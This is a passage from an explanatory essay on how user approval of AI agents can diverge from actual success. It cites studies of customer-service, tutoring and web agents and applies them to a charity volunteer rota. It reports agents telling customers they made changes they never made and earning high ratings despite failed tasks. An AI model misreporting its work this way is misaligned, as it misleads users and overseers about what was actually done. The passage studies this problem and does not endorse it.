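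The readers also had less information than a real customer, who would eventually find out whether the refund arrived. They saw only the conversation, in which the agent might politely report a change it had never made. The same researchers had a language model judge a larger set of conversations, and showed it the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of the whole set. When a model saw only the conversation, as the readers had, 32.7% of those it found satisfactory had failed. Seeing evidence of what the agent did seems to have mattered a great deal, although the two judges also followed different instructions.

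Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in maths tutoring, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. They do not report how often lower-rated conversations ended in a wrong answer, so we cannot tell whether higher ratings went with correct answers.

Approval can also fall once users check the result. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated websites on behalf of simulated users, who rated the work from 1 to 5. On tasks where the agent had failed to make the change the user wanted, the average rating fell from 3.55 at delivery to 2.39 after the simulated user had looked at the site. Part of this drop came from lower second ratings for agents that had correctly stopped when the user asked them to. Real shoppers' approval of one of the chatbots that Liang and colleagues tested fell similarly.

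The coordinator can apply this by looking at evidence of the outcome before she approves the rota. She could ask the agent to show the rota as each volunteer will receive it, which would make it plain that Ruth locks up at eleven and opens at eight. But the automatic checks in *GAUGE* worked because somebody had already written down what each customer wanted, and nobody has done that for the late-shift rule. The closest the charity can get to an independent check is to count how many volunteers ask to swap or fail to turn up in the first month.
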